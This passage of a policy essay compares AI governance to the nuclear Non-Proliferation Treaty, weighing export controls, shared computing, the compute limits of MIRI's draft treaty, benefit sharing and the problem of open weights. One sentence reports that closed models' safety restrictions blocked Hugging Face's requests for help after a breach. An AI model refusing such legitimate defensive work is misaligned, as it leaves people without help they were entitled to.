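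Narrower controls have continued and seem to slow some developers. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that Washington had tightened its rules for Asian data centres that rent computing to Chinese firms. One of those firms, Zhipu AI, had reportedly delayed its releases. American companies were also making it harder to train a model on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

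These controls slow the development of all capable models, including tools, and do nothing to stop a user from converting a model they already have. Suppliers can refuse to sell an enrichment plant without much effect on the rest of the buyer's economy, because the plant does little except enrich uranium. By contrast, the same AI chips can run medical software, a chatbot or an agent. Chinese companies also publish most of the best downloadable models, so an American-led group of suppliers could not restrict those weights without China's cooperation.

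### Jointly run computing

The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 proposed giving all dangerous nuclear plants to an international authority. Hatz cites Emery-Xu and colleagues, who revived that idea for new technologies in 2024. For AI, the authority could own the largest data centres, keep the weights of the most capable models there and give every member access to their answers. A large data centre owned by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

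The 1946 plan relied on delay, because a government that seized a plant would need a year or more to turn it into a useful arsenal. A government that seized a data centre holding model weights could use the models the same day, and could copy them before anyone took the building back. Spreading the data centres among rival powers would give more governments that opportunity. The authority would also lose control of a model once somebody could run it on smaller machines elsewhere.

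### Monitoring training and use

The most detailed proposal for AI safeguards comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty's preamble is modelled on the NPT's, and its terms limit AI training by the number of arithmetic operations involved.

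| Training | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| New model, up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors must approve the run in advance, and developers may use only listed methods |
| New model, above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for activities such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |

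Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the declared work. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would let a data centre run models but not train them, because training needs much faster connections.

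This would allow people to keep using existing services such as ChatGPT, where monitoring for agents is weakest. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. Someone who turns a tool into an agent may change only how the model is used. The chips produce the same text whether a person reads it or a program acts on it, and that program can run on another computer.

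Scher and colleagues accepted this gap because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence. They say that stronger models would require controls on use as well, and developers have since released much stronger models.

The limits would also go out of date. Enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes as much separative work today as in 1970, but the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods, while the NPT has no comparable restriction on research.

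Hatz cites a more hopeful study by Mauricio Baker, which argues that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as nuclear verification. This would require governments to focus on hardware and develop verification methods in advance.

### Sharing the benefits

The AI counterpart of Article IV would reward states that accept the restrictions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons both offer help with peaceful uses as a reason to join. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) builds a framework on this idea. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits (especially with poorer countries), and keep chips from states that refused to join. The benefits could include cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, or cash.

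O'Keefe warns that a state could leave the agreement and keep the computing equipment and model weights it had received. The NPT has the same problem with withdrawal under Article X, but it is worse for AI because nobody can verify that a state has deleted every copy of the weights. Suppliers could avoid it by keeping the model on their own computers and selling or donating only its outputs. That would resemble Article V's arrangement for peaceful nuclear explosions.

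This kind of access would leave the recipient dependent on the supplier, which was India's objection to Article V and Iran's complaint about foreign fuel. It would not fully prevent conversion either, since a customer can feed the AI's answers into a program that acts on them, and the supplier would have to watch for that. The offer is also less appealing than it was in July 2024, when O'Keefe described agents that could run complex business operations as a future possibility. Much of what companies now pay for is work done by agents, so a promise of tools alone would leave out some of the most valuable benefits.

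### A rule about system properties

Article II prohibits nuclear explosive devices whatever their purpose. An AI rule of the same type would prohibit systems with certain properties, such as Aguirre's combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

But autonomy depends on the scaffolding as well as the model, so an inspector could approve a model as a harmless tool and a user could make it autonomous the next day by changing the scaffolding.

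The draft treaty has a similar difficulty with its main prohibition. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test for that. It therefore treats any unauthorised training beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. William Foster interpreted the NPT in the opposite way and did not count safeguarded enrichment as making a weapon.

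Training computation is easy to define and fairly easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit models' abilities directly, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

### Openly released weights

Every remedy so far works less well when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

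Other estimates vary with the test and the date. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for cybersecurity. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware suggested that the tighter American rules could increase Chinese models' lag to nine months.

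If a company found that its newest closed model makes a dangerous agent, governments would have about four months before anyone could download a comparable model, assuming the average lag holds. That is within the 3 to 12 months the IAEA estimates it takes to turn low-enriched uranium into bomb parts. But the IAEA's estimate is for one state that has decided to make a bomb, while a published model becomes available to everyone at once.

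Governments could use those months to stop the release, but they could not undo it. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can prevent people from using weights already published. They think an agreement could still prevent large modifications, which is the reason for the limit of 10²³ operations on further training.

That limit would stop some conversions but miss others. The same draft puts the training of DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A tenth of that, roughly the minimum share DeepSeek reported for the later training of a successor, would be 3 × 10²³, three times the limit. But Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only 3.3 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter (weight) in use, so one pass through that data would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations for a model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time. That is about 17,000 times below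 the level at which the draft requires approval.

Even the larger conversion might escape notice, because it could be done on chips that inspectors would not monitor. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s running continuously would reach 10²³ operations in about ten weeks and 3 × 10²³ in about seven months. The draft forbids such training even on unmonitored chips, and memory limits would make it difficult for the largest models.

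The biggest open models cannot practically run on ordinary computers, so monitoring data centres could limit how many people run them and on what scale. Governments could also forbid future releases, but they would face strong opposition. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that after the White House suggested in July 2026 that American firms be banned from using Chinese models, 235 companies signed a letter against restrictions on open models. By then Chinese models accounted for 63 percent of companies' usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models.

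Open models also have defensive uses. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company turned to leading closed models for help, but their safety restrictions blocked its requests. It used Zhipu's open GLM instead, @IT reports.

### Drawing the line at training

Supporters of controls can concede that conversion is easy and regulate an earlier step, the training of leading models, which still takes thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, and that those with 100,000 are very hard to hide. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be difficult to find. Chip production is easier to watch, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. An agreement could therefore limit which models are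 trained without anyone having to find out how they are used. The closest nuclear equivalent is the United Arab Emirates' promise not to enrich or reprocess.

This is a good answer to critics who say AI has no controllable input, at least for new models and as long as training remains expensive. But a limit on computation restricts tools as well as agents. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, each took at least four times the computation the draft allows. A company would need an exception to train a new general-purpose tool of that size, and the developers of a highly capable Scientist AI would probably need one too. Apart from such exceptions, peaceful use under the draft would consist of existing models, smaller new ones and specialised systems.

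At the same stage, inspectors could enforce a narrower rule that allows large predictors but prohibits training them to act. Under the draft, a developer planning a run above 10²² operations must show inspectors its training code and data. Inspectors could check these for training of that kind, for example in simulated environments like the 1,800 that DeepSeek used. This would be somewhat like leaving plutonium in used fuel, where a state must take another large and visible step before it can use the plutonium. The rule would fail if a model's predictions were good enough to run an agent without such training, or if someone published the weights and others secretly trained the model to act.

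Delay makes either version harder. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above their main limit by mid-2025, and they expect chips to spread further and secret data centres to become more likely. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to adopt their draft. Just as the NPT's negotiators had to let five states keep the weapons they already had, negotiators of an AI agreement would have to accept that everyone who has downloaded a capable model can keep it.
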